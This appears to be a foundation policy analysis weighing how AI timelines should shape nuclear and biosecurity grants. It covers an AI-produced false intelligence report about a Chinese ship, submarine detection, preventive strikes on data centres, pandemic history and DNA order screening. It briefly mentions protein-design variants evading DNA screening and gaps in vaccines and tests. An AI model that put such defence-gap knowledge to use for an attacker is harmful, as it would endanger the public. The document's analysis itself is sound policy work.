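In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported this for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. Schuler (2026) recounts in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached a false conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the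 report looked like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate.

They began to prepare an interception. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying.

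One of CNN's four anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said the episode "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, gave no immediate comment. The other outlets relied on CNN, so they don't independently confirm its account. The outline is believable, but "almost started a war" is one person's opinion. China might have responded to a boarding with only a furious protest.

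A close precedent from 1993 involved no AI. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships shadowed it for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. China was humiliated and angry, but it didn't fight.

People who think AI changes little here can point to cases where investigators blamed other causes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the investigation of an American missile strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school in February. The investigators blamed a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not share data. Better software might have prevented these failures. AI may still have contributed, however, since the military was using it to select targets on a large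 scale in the same war and may have had less time to look for notes.

False intelligence predates AI, as the sceptics say, and in the ship's case ordinary human checking worked. But AI let one analyst merge public and secret sources in a single query, without the colleagues who would once have done parts of the work and might have objected. The second use of AI then made a guess look like a finished product. The Maritime Executive reports, again from CNN's sources, that comparable errors had happened before and that the military has no joint guidelines for catching them. The Pentagon had adopted a strategy in January to become an "AI-first" force, so such reports will probably become more common.

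A rough chain of probabilities helps to judge the size of the danger. Suppose AI produces ten errors a year that could lead to a confrontation with a nuclear power. If people miss one in ten of them, one in 20 of those leads to fighting, and one in 50 such fights goes nuclear, the risk is:

10 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% a year

Every input is a guess, but if these guesses are right, AI-assisted errors would raise the annual risk from 0.5% to 0.6%. Halving the share of errors that people miss would lower the annual risk by 0.05 percentage points, a tenth of the baseline. Since the problem already exists, a project that helped armed forces label and check AI-assisted intelligence would be just as valuable in its first year whether transformative AI came in 2030 or 2070.

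### AI that finds submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to retaliate. A country that could lose its whole arsenal in one surprise attack can't reliably threaten to strike back, so the larger powers hide some of their missiles in submarines or on trucks. AI might help an attacker find these missiles by combining faint clues from sonar, satellites, radio traffic and maintenance patterns. The attacker could then disarm the other country, or that country could fire early because it feared being disarmed.

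An attacker would have to find nearly everything. If it has an independent chance q of locating each of n submarines, its chance of locating all of them at once is q^n.

| Chance of finding each submarine | 1 at sea | 4 at sea | 8 at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 92% |

Even with a 90% chance of success against each boat, an attacker facing eight of them would more likely than not miss at least one, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. A smaller power with only one submarine on patrol is in a much weaker position. The table is probably too reassuring because it assumes the chances are independent, while a method that finds one submarine is likely to work on its sister ships.

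Mobile missiles are hard to target because they can move before a warhead arrives. If a launcher drives at 50 kilometres an hour and the attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 25 kilometres of where the attacker last saw it, a circle of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys launchers within four kilometres, it would take about 40 to cover the circle. An attacker that could track the launcher continuously and redirect the warhead in flight would need only one. Roads and terrain reduce the area to search, while decoys and tunnels make the search harder.

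AI can extract more from sensor data, but it can't recover a signal that no sensor recorded. Seawater blocks light and most radio waves within a short distance, so tracking submarines across an ocean would take a lot of new equipment as well as better software. A country can also use AI to hide its submarines, by planning quieter routes or faking the signals that an attacker looks for. No public evidence shows that any country can locate all of a rival's missile submarines at once. During the Cold War, the US Navy tracked many Soviet submarines using underwater microphones, without modern AI, and neither side attacked.

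Large arsenals also help the defender. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an estimate that China's arsenal will grow from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. If an attack destroyed 99% of the arsenal, six warheads would survive today and 15 in 2035, and few leaders would accept even six nuclear explosions on their cities.

A successful disarming attack would therefore almost certainly need transformative AI, and perhaps years of construction afterwards. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues more generally that a state with advanced AI would still have to turn it into usable power, which might sometimes prove unworkable.

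The fear of such an attack could arrive much sooner. A government that suspected its submarines were no longer safe might put missiles on higher alert or let junior officers launch them. It might also build its own Dead Hand, the system the Soviet Union built because it feared a surprise attack. So AI that never finds a submarine could still raise the risk of an accidental launch. If the board expects transformative AI in 2060, it can leave this problem to later grants. If it expects transformative AI in 2030, now is the time to support talks about which submarine-tracking activities each side would find intolerable.

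### War over AI itself

A government might attack because it thinks a rival is about to gain permanent superiority by building AI. Political scientists call this preventive war, and the reasoning behind it predates AI. A state has a reason to fight now if it expects to be much weaker later.

The calculation has four parts. Let q be the chance that the rival's project succeeds, d the loss to the attacker if it does, s the chance that an attack stops it, and c the cost of the war. Attacking looks worthwhile if:

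s × q × d > c

Suppose the war would mean a loss of 30, on a scale where 100 is all that the state has to lose. Some leaders might think that the rival has an even chance of success, that its success would mean a loss of 40, and that an attack has an even chance of working. For them, attacking would prevent an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 10. That is less than 30, so they hold back. Other leaders might be sure of the rival's success, put the loss at 90 and give the attack an 80% chance of working. For them the figure is 0.8 × 90 = 72, so they attack. The loss from war is the same in both cases, so the decisions differ only because the leaders' beliefs about AI differ.

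Nuclear retaliation could raise c to nearly 100, which would rule out an attack under almost any beliefs. The danger comes from leaders who wrongly expect retaliation to be limited.

In their 2025 proposal for a superintelligence strategy, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of attack could keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, if any state made an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, with methods from covert cyberattacks to possible strikes on data centres. Each state would hold back because it knew this. The three think the AI superpowers are already in this position, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

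Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power promises to respond to an unmistakable attack. Under the new scheme, a government would have to strike first, based on an estimate of how capable another country's AI was about to become. CNAS notes that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) may be neither sudden nor observable. If so, a state could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Sabotage may also only delay a project if its owners have copies of the model elsewhere.

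The analogy between AGI and nuclear weapons may be misleading. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to affect international politics the way other technologies without a direct destructive effect have. On that view, the balance of power would not tip at a single moment, so states would have much less reason to strike pre-emptively. This criticism seems right about the technology, but leaders who believe the analogy anyway could still see a reason to strike.

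There is some evidence that people near government take the idea seriously. CNAS thinks a race to AGI could raise the risk of military conflict, and it recommends that American officials rehearse scenarios in which they would intervene to stop China from reaching AGI. At an online event in September, Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS paper, discussed measures ranging from diplomacy to physical strikes on Chinese data centres. He acknowledged that strikes could lead to full-scale war, according to the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026).

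The reaction was quick. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called it reckless to risk war between two nuclear powers because a data centre might one day run AGI. Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and the American mainland. He also wanted a stronger nuclear arsenal, and said his aim was to deter an attack.

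This is easy to overstate. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, is more alarming than the think tank's recommendation, which is for an exercise. Hu is a commentator and doesn't set Chinese policy. CNAS also finds that China's AI community, unlike Silicon Valley, doesn't have AGI as its guiding aim, and that the prospects for talks have improved since the two countries' leaders discussed AI in May. But a proposal to strike the mainland of a nuclear power, even as an exercise, shows how a belief about AI can enter military planning.

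In Williams and colleagues' survey, the median expert forecast a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, and roughly triple that if Russia and the United States fought each other. As a rough estimate, if a clash over data centres were as dangerous, each 10% chance of one would add about one percentage point to the 5%.

Rivalry over AI is unusual because it depends less on AI itself than on leaders believing that transformative AI is near, and they could be wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology's survey suggests that this belief is already common among national security practitioners who follow AI closely. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether the greater danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. In the ambiguous period, a false rumour of a breakthrough could do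 as much harm as a real breakthrough.

### How the date changes the mix

Automated launch, AI in warning and advice, and AI errors in intelligence can all add to nuclear risk with 2026 technology. The threats to submarines and mobile missiles, and war over AI itself, mostly depend on transformative AI being close or on governments thinking it is. Short AI timelines therefore change which AI dangers a nuclear programme should work on.

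To see how much, start with an AI-independent risk of 0.5% a year. Suppose the three present-day dangers add 0.1 percentage points every year, and the other two add 0.3 points a year, but only in the last three years before transformative AI. Both additions are guesses. The total risk before transformative AI is 3.8% with a five-year window and 27% with a 50-year one, and it divides up like this:

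| Source of the risk | Share with a 5-year window | Share with a 50-year window |
|---|---|---|
| Would exist without AI | 64% | 81% |
| Automated launch, warning and advice, intelligence errors | 13% | 16% |
| Threats to retaliation, war over AI | 23% | 3% |

The share for present-day dangers changes little. With the shorter window, the share in the last row is about eight times as large. The dangers in that row are no greater in absolute terms, but they make up more of the total because the window includes fewer ordinary years.

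Trustees will also disagree most about the last row. If the final three years each added three percentage points instead of 0.3, those dangers would make up about three-quarters of the risk in a five-year window, and the total would rise to about 11%. That is still half of the 22% from 50 years at 0.5%, so the shorter window would still carry less total risk. Neither the simulations nor the ship incident supports a figure as high as three points a year. Anyone who uses it is relying on a view of how governments would behave in the last years of a race, for which there is no precedent.

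A trustee can support spending the foundation's nuclear budget on better checking of AI-assisted intelligence without believing in short timelines. To support grants on strikes against data centres or the safety of missile submarines, a trustee would have to believe in short timelines, or at least think that governments will come to believe in them. Unless the staff find much better evidence about the final years, they should plan for most of the nuclear risk to come from causes that would exist without AI.

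## Counting the risks that need no AI

People who want biosecurity and nuclear work to stay independent of AI usually begin by pointing out that pandemics, laboratory escapes and nuclear false alarms happened long before chatbots, and that most of their causes still exist.

### Outbreaks, accidents and weapons programmes

The table lists some of the main biological events since 1918. The death tolls for the older pandemics are rough.

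| Date | Event | Likely cause | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918–20 | Influenza | Natural | Perhaps 50 million deaths |
| 1957–58 | Influenza | Natural | Over 1 million deaths |
| 1968–70 | Influenza | Natural | About 1 million deaths |
| 1977–78 | Influenza | Laboratory or vaccine trial | Perhaps 700,000 deaths |
| 1978 | Smallpox in Birmingham, England | Laboratory | One death |
| 1979 | Anthrax in Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union | Weapons plant | At least 66 deaths |
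| Since 1981 | HIV/AIDS | Natural | Over 40 million deaths |
| 2001 | Anthrax letters in the United States | Government scientist, according to the FBI | Five deaths |
| 2003–04 | SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing | Laboratories | 11 cases, one death |
| 2019 | Brucellosis in Lanzhou, China | Vaccine factory | Over 10,000 infections |
| Since 2019 | COVID-19 | Disputed (animals or a laboratory) | About 15 million deaths by the end of 2021 |

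Four of these pandemics killed about a million people or more, excluding HIV, which spread over decades. Four in 109 years is about 3.7% a year. At that rate, the chance of another is 17% over five years and 43% over 15. Even a trustee who expects transformative AI in 2031 should therefore allow a one-in-six chance that a major pandemic comes first.

Counting pandemics like these also shrinks AI's share of biological risk. In the earlier example, AI accounts for 57% of a 0.7% annual risk of a large human-caused outbreak. Adding this 3.7% cuts AI's share to about 9%.

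That sum treats all large outbreaks as equally bad. Humans have survived natural diseases for some 300,000 years, so those diseases alone probably pose very little risk of extinction, and Ord attributed nearly all of his estimate of biological risk to engineered pandemics. A board that wants to prevent another COVID-19 should therefore give the historical record a lot of weight, while one that cares only about extinction should give it much less.

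The 1977 influenza is the best evidence that an accident can cause a pandemic. The strain was almost identical to ones that had circulated around 1950, which is hard to explain unless somebody had kept it in a freezer. One such event in about 75 years of modern virology is a rate of 1.3% a year, about four times the 0.3% that experts estimate for all human-caused epidemics of that size. A single event can't establish a rate, but it is a reason to doubt that 0.3% is too high.

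State programmes have been the largest source of deliberate biological risk. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how big it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. In recent years the US government has said it believes Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes.

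### False alarms and ten-minute decisions

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, software that simulated an attack had somehow got into the live display. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president on board.

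Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, counts three more American malfunctions within months. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip apparently changed some zeros to twos in a routine count of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but commanders called off the alert because the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, warned President Carter that there might be another false alert, but said the people reading the data would keep it from escalating.

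In the best-known false alarm, in September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected an error and waited for other evidence of an attack, but none came. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

None of these five alarms led to a launch, but five are too few to show that the risk from each was low. Even if each had carried a 45% chance of starting a war, there would have been a 5% chance of getting through all of them. The true risk per alarm was surely far lower than 45%, since the crews had other sensors to consult. The political scientist Scott Sagan nevertheless doubts Brown's reassurance. He argues that the same errors could have gone much worse during a serious crisis, or if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test.

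The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide after a real alarm, and a missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in half the time one from Russia would take.

The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* dates this arrangement to 1948, and 61% of Americans are uncomfortable with it. It also depends on ordinary objects. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away the trousers that held his launch-code card, and the FBI later found the card in a bin.

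A president does not have to launch on a warning, because enough American forces would survive a first strike to retaliate afterwards, as Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* Supporters of the present system add that having both a fast and a slow option strengthens deterrence. It is reassuring that the rules allow a president to wait, but nobody knows what a frightened leader would do with eight minutes left.

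Some nuclear weapons are kept ready to launch quickly. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from SIPRI, the Stockholm research institute that tracks arsenals, estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles. Nearly all of them are American or Russian.

### Arms control at the end of 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to its central limits while the two sides worked out a replacement. President Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, says Washington never formally answered, which offended Moscow more than a refusal would have. Either way, the two countries have no agreed limits,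 though Russia says it will stay within the old limits as long as the United States does.

On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they gave no time frame and announced no arms control talks. The five main nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010, without tangible results on disarmament. The most hopeful sign may be that Xi's statement, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

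For the dialogue, Lewis proposes that each country pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, the old treaty's limit. In their last exchange of figures, in September 2022, Washington reported 659 and Moscow 540, and Lewis puts China at about 492. No country would have to cut anything, and the counting could be done by satellite. But the pledge would not limit warheads, so each country could still load more onto its existing missiles.

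Meanwhile, nuclear arsenals are growing. SIPRI finds that China's is growing fastest, and it expects American and Russian deployments to rise. In May, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

If losing limits and inspections raised the annual risk of nuclear conflict from 0.5% to 0.6%, it would add as much risk as the earlier rough guess for automated launch, AI advice and AI errors in intelligence combined. Nobody has measured either effect, but a nuclear risk programme that dropped arms control to study AI could easily be neglecting a risk as large as the one it took up.

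### Preparing for the wrong attacker

History also gives some idea of who develops and uses biological weapons. The biggest biological weapons programmes belonged to governments, and the FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, premises and trained scientists, yet its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s killed nobody. A biosecurity programme designed only for amateurs using chatbots might spend most of its money defending against the kind of attacker who has done the least damage so far.

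Different attackers call for different defences. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a RAND report from August that sorts attackers into six types, from a poorly resourced individual to a state that nearly matches the United States in AI and biology. Cutting off information and materials may stop the individual but mostly won't stop the state, which other governments have to deter.

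The forecasts discussed earlier implied that about two-thirds of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak does not depend on novices' skills. If so, a perfect barrier against novices would remove at most a third of the risk. A project that halved the other two-thirds, such as one that made laboratories safer and state programmes easier to expose, would do just as much good.

People who favour an AI focus can reply that it doesn't have to centre on amateurs. The users in Anthropic's five misuse cases were scientists. Outsiders disagree about how many worked for governments. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina tentatively links one of the five to a state or military group, but Weber called the cases state-sponsored. Either way, the foundation's staff could write a scenario in which a government laboratory uses AI agents.

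They can also say that past attacks took place when attacking was very hard, so the record may understate the danger from novices. Both replies are right, but neither justifies a plan built around a lone amateur.

### If the forecasts are wrong

Some projects would be useful only if transformative AI arrived soon, say within ten years. A trustee who puts the chance of that at one in four should count only a quarter of such a project's value, so it has to be four times as good as a project that is useful whether or not AI arrives by then. If the trustee puts the chance at three in four, it has to be a third better.

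A missed forecast could also hurt good projects. If a foundation has justified all its laboratory safety grants by saying that transformative AI is imminent, and it hasn't arrived by 2036, the staff will struggle to defend renewing the grants, even though the laboratories will be as risky as ever.

This objection is weaker for dangers that need only today's models, since those remain even if AI advances more slowly than forecast. Justifications that don't mention AI can also fail. In 2021, in the middle of a pandemic, the White House proposed spending $65 billion to prepare for the next one, and Congress never funded the plan on anything like that scale. Interest in pandemics fades a few years after each one, so a case that rests on history alone is not especially durable. A grant is safer if staff can defend it both with and without reference to AI.

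### Experts who would be hard to replace

A foundation can cut a nuclear programme in one meeting but may need years to build another. The Arms Control Association reports that American and Chinese officials last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023. The United States broke off its strategic talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. With no treaty to implement, governments have little reason to train new inspectors and negotiators, so foundations may be paying for much of the remaining expertise.

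The Shenzhen dialogue would need such people if it ever started. Even the simple pledge Lewis proposes requires someone to decide whether China's empty silos count and which of its bombers do.

Suppose a small team costs $1 million a year, and there is a 10% chance each year that serious talks begin. Keeping the team for five years costs $5 million, and there is a 41% chance that talks begin in that time. If the foundation disbands the team and rebuilding it takes four years, any opening for talks that lasts less than four years will close before a new team is ready.

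The example supports keeping a core of experts, but it doesn't help much in deciding how to spend the rest of a $10 million nuclear budget. Expertise on AI in nuclear systems is also scarce and slow to build, so waiting to build it would do harm too. The Nuclear Threat Initiative complained that AI developers and nuclear operators don't understand each other's work. Strictly separating the fields would make that worse. An arms control specialist who takes a few months to learn how AI could affect early warning keeps their existing skills and gains scarce ones.

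### Whether ordinary biosecurity covers AI-made pandemics

Threat-agnostic defences such as respirators would also work against an AI-designed virus, and early detection, isolation, contact tracing and fast vaccine production would help. Similarly, giving a president more time to decide how to respond makes a false alarm less dangerous, whether it comes from a faulty chip or a faulty AI system. Sceptics of an AI focus conclude that ordinary biosecurity already covers AI-made pandemics, so labelling the work as AI-related adds little.

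Biology gives them some support. A pathogen can reach people in only so many ways. Jetelina adds that viruses tend to be either very lethal or very contagious, and that changing this is hard. But smallpox killed about three in ten of the people it infected and still spread around the world.

The claim holds best for physical barriers, which don't have to be designed for a particular germ. Even there, how much protection is enough depends on the scenario. Suppose masks and cleaner air cut transmission by 75%. If each patient would otherwise infect three people, the number falls to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out. If each would otherwise infect ten, it falls to 2.5 and the outbreak keeps growing. A planner who considered only past influenza pandemics might buy far too little of the right equipment.

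Attackers can also choose where an outbreak starts. A natural pandemic usually begins in one place. If cases double every three days, an attack in ten cities at once has a head start of 3.3 doublings, or about ten days, over an outbreak that begins in one city. A response plan could absorb that loss of time if it had a month to spare, but not if it had only a week.

Several pathogens at once would be harder to handle than one. If a country's factories need six months to make enough of one vaccine, they need about 18 months for three that use the same equipment. Hospitals would have to tell the diseases apart before treating them, but the same respirator would work against all three.

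The claim is weakest for defences that must recognise the threat. Many tests look for a known genetic sequence, and a vaccine trains the body to attack particular parts of a germ, so someone who changed those features might defeat both. Companies that make synthetic DNA have a similar problem because they mostly screen orders against a list of dangerous sequences. ScholarPeer recounts that researchers used protein-design software to produce variants that the screening tools did not reliably catch, though they patched the gap afterwards.

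People worked on pathogens that could evade defences before AI could help them. Soviet scientists worked on antibiotic-resistant plague and anthrax, so a good biosecurity plan should have covered this threat decades ago. AI may put such work within reach of more people and shorten the time between new variants. A plan that assumes each gap in defences, once closed, will stay closed for years could then fail, even if it was adequate in 2020.

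The sceptics are mostly right about which kinds of protection to buy, but often wrong about how much to buy, how fast, and how often to update it. RAND's analysts designed their defences for events at least ten times as bad as COVID-19. The past century had few events on that scale, so someone who plans only from the historical record will probably prepare for something smaller.

Nuclear safeguards can fail in a similar way. In June 1980, officers could check the faulty computer's warnings against satellites and radars that were separate from it. Suppose two independent systems would each wrongly confirm one false alarm in 100. Both would wrongly confirm the same alarm only once in 10,000. If AI software merges their data before anyone sees it, one fault could produce both confirmations, and the chance could rise to about one in 100. Researchers who studied only the old accidents might recommend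 better chips without checking whether officers can still see the separate readings.

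## Sorting projects by how soon they work and whether AI changes them

A respirator stockpile and an arms treaty can both be worth having, but the stockpile might protect people next year and the treaty not until 2036. Transformative AI could arrive in between, so the board needs to know how much of each project's benefit would come before then. The staff can work this out roughly from a few estimates for each grant.

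### The estimates

For each project, the staff should write down its lead time, how long its effect lasts, the fraction by which it cuts the annual risk, and its chance of working at all. The risk it removes before transformative AI arrives is then roughly:

annual risk × fraction cut × chance of success × years of effect inside the window

A project's years of effect run from the end of its lead time until the effect wears off or transformative AI arrives, whichever comes first. A project whose lead time ends after transformative AI arrives scores zero.

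The last step is to ask whether AI raises the project's value, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. This is easiest to answer one number at a time. AI that makes attacks more common raises the annual risk, so any defence that still works becomes more valuable. AI that helps attackers evade a defence reduces the fraction of the risk that the defence cuts, and AI that speeds up engineering shortens the lead time. The staff should count each effect only once. If they have already raised the annual risk to allow for AI, they shouldn't add a bonus because a project sounds relevant to AI.

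### A quick project against a slow one

Suppose two projects cost the same and address a catastrophe with an annual risk of 1%. Project A starts working after one year, lasts ten years and cuts the risk by 5%. Project B starts after eight years, lasts 30 and cuts the risk by 30%. If both are certain to work, they prevent this much risk before transformative AI:

| | 5-year window | 15-year window |
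|---|---|---|
| Project A | 0.2 percentage points (4 years of effect) | 0.5 points (10 years) |
| Project B | Nothing | 2.1 points (7 years) |

A is ahead by 0.2 points in the short window, and B is ahead by 1.6 points in the long one. If these are the only two possible windows, A is the better choice only if the short one is at least eight times as likely as the long one, a probability of at least 89%. Few forecasters are that confident of transformative AI within five years.

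B might fail. If it has a one-in-ten chance of success, its 2.1 points shrink to 0.21, and A is the better choice however the board weights the two windows. A trustee who gives the short window a 25% chance should prefer B if it has at least a 27% chance of success. A trustee who gives the short window a 75% chance should prefer B only if it has at least a 52% chance. Their disagreement about timelines therefore only roughly doubles the chance of success B needs. Two people's estimates of whether a treaty will succeed could easily differ tenfold, so a board that spends its whole meeting on timelines may be arguing about the smaller uncertainty.

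The example also favors A in two ways. First, it leaves out windows longer than 15 years. Over 50 years, B would have all 30 of its years of effect, and even with a one-in-ten chance of success it would prevent about 0.9 points, compared with 0.5 for A. Second, the example counts no benefits after transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in five years, but there is a 5% chance that the old risk continues and that B still gets finished and works, that chance alone is worth about 0.45 points, more than twice what A achieves inside the window.

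### How long real projects take

The table uses published figures and past cases where they exist. An asterisk marks a rough guess.

| Project | Lead time | How long the effect lasts | Cost | Effect of AI on its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask stockpile | 1–2 years | 10–20 years | Under $500 million for 30 million American workers | Raises it |
| Clean indoor air | 2 years for a tested emergency guide, 10 or more for most buildings* | As long as people maintain the equipment | $5–10 million a year for the guide | Raises it |
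| Pathogen surveillance by sequencing | 2 years | As long as funding lasts | Under about $100 million a year | Raises it |
| DNA synthesis screening | 1 year for American federal grantees, 4 for most suppliers worldwide | Perhaps 5–10 years without upgrades* | $1–14 per customer check | Raises it, unless evasion becomes easy |
| AI model safeguards | Months* | Until unprotected models catch up | Mostly paid by AI companies* | All of its value comes from AI |
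| Vaccine platforms | Under 9 months for a new vaccine, decades for a new platform | Decades* | Billions of dollars* | Lowers it for basic research |
| Nuclear fail-safe reviews | 2 years, then up to 5 for new hardware | 5–10 years, less for software* | Not published | Raises it |
| Crisis hotlines | Under a year once both sides want one | Decades | Low* | Raises it slightly* |
| Arms reductions | 1 day to 19 years | Decades, if governments comply | $1 million a year for a small expert team* | Changes it little* |
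| Field-building | 6 months to 5 years* | A career* | $100,000 a year per trainee* | Depends on the skills |

Some rows have a very wide range because one label covers projects that work in different ways. A foundation that dropped "arms reductions" or "clean indoor air" for being slow would also lose the projects under those labels that work quickly.

Defences against AI-assisted attacks also need to be ready by the time models gain the dangerous ability, which is earlier than the arrival of transformative AI. ScholarPeer reports that the hardest of the nine defences in RAND's August report need more than four years to build, and that several would be weaker if the United States acted alone. If work on the hardest ones began in 2027, they would be ready in 2031 at the earliest. Guerra, who led the RAND report, argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026) that there is still time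 to build layered defences first. She told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

### Snyder-Beattie's plan for simple physical defences

The most detailed public plan with a short deadline comes from Andrew Snyder-Beattie, the grantmaker who thinks $50 million of respirators could protect Norway. In *The four pillars* (October 2025), he argues that preparing a separate vaccine for each known germ can't keep up with a determined attacker, who can choose or invent a germ without a vaccine. But every germ has to get into a body, and one that causes a catastrophe has to spread widely, which makes it detectable. He would therefore rely on masks, protected buildings and early detection to keep society running while scientists develop medical treatments. He thinks the first three might be in place by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

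AI timelines had little effect on the plan's design but may have influenced its schedule. When 80,000 Hours asked whether AI was the reason for the deadline of two and a half years, Snyder-Beattie said "possibly". He also thought the work could be done that fast, and that even a 10% chance of AI speeding up the creation of bioweapons would justify a sprint.

The respirators are for people who would have to leave home to keep power plants, water supplies and hospitals running. Estimates of their number in the United States range from 12 million to 45 million. Snyder-Beattie's target is 30 million respirators for less than $500 million, or under $17 each. At $50 each, near the top of what he expects a good one to cost, 30 million would cost $1.5 billion. Some overseas manufacturers say they can make them for less than $5. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure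 with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* makes a similar case for storing them for essential workers.

People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep, so they need rooms with clean air. In an ordinary pandemic, staying away from others may be enough, but it wouldn't be if mirror bacteria were living in soil and dust. Filters remove germs from the air, and far-UVC lamps kill them with ultraviolet light that barely penetrates skin. Triethylene glycol vapour also kills germs and appears very safe to breathe. American factories already make enough triethylene glycol each year to treat the air in all the country's industrial buildings.

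Fitting lamps or better ventilation in most buildings would probably take more than a decade, because owners replace such equipment slowly. Snyder-Beattie proposes a faster route: a guidebook or AI assistant good enough for a randomly chosen group of people to protect a building within two weeks, using household or stockpiled materials. For example, they might turn insulation into an air filter and use a furnace fan to push clean air indoors. The goal is to cut the germs that get in by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. He calls the idea speculative, and the obvious first grant would pay for tests of whether it works. At $5–10 million a year, the foundation could afford those tests on its own.

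Detection relies on metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample of sewage or nasal fluid, whereas a normal test checks for one named germ. Software can then flag an unfamiliar sequence that becomes more common each week. Snyder-Beattie wants to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before it has infected most of the world. If infections double every three days, it must be detected when about 0.1% of people have been infected, because nine doublings, or 27 days, would take the figure past 50%. A month is long enough to distribute stockpiled masks but far too short to manufacture them, so the detection grant is worth much more if someone has also paid for the stockpile.

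The end of 2027 was a target for a concerted effort that still had no leaders when he announced it, so the staff should probably add a year or two. The masks would still be useful even if the stockpile were not ready until the end of 2030, because they would provide a year of protection inside a five-year window and last at least another nine years if transformative AI came late.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

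Someone who wants to build a virus from scratch usually has to buy pieces of DNA. A supplier that screens orders compares each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checks that the customer is a real scientist. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports an assessment of more than 200 other points for interrupting an attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets. None looked as promising as screening DNA orders, because an order for smallpox genes reveals far more about a buyer's plans than an order for pipettes does.

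By 2030, IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, an attacker who chose suppliers at random would be refused about 72% of the time, but could try again. Suppose each refusal has a 50% chance of ending the attempt, because the supplier calls the police or the attacker loses nerve. The attacker would eventually get the DNA 44% of the time, compared with 78% if only 40% of suppliers screened and 90% if only 20% did. IFP's own model shows a similar pattern, with little benefit at low coverage and much more once coverage passes 50–60%.

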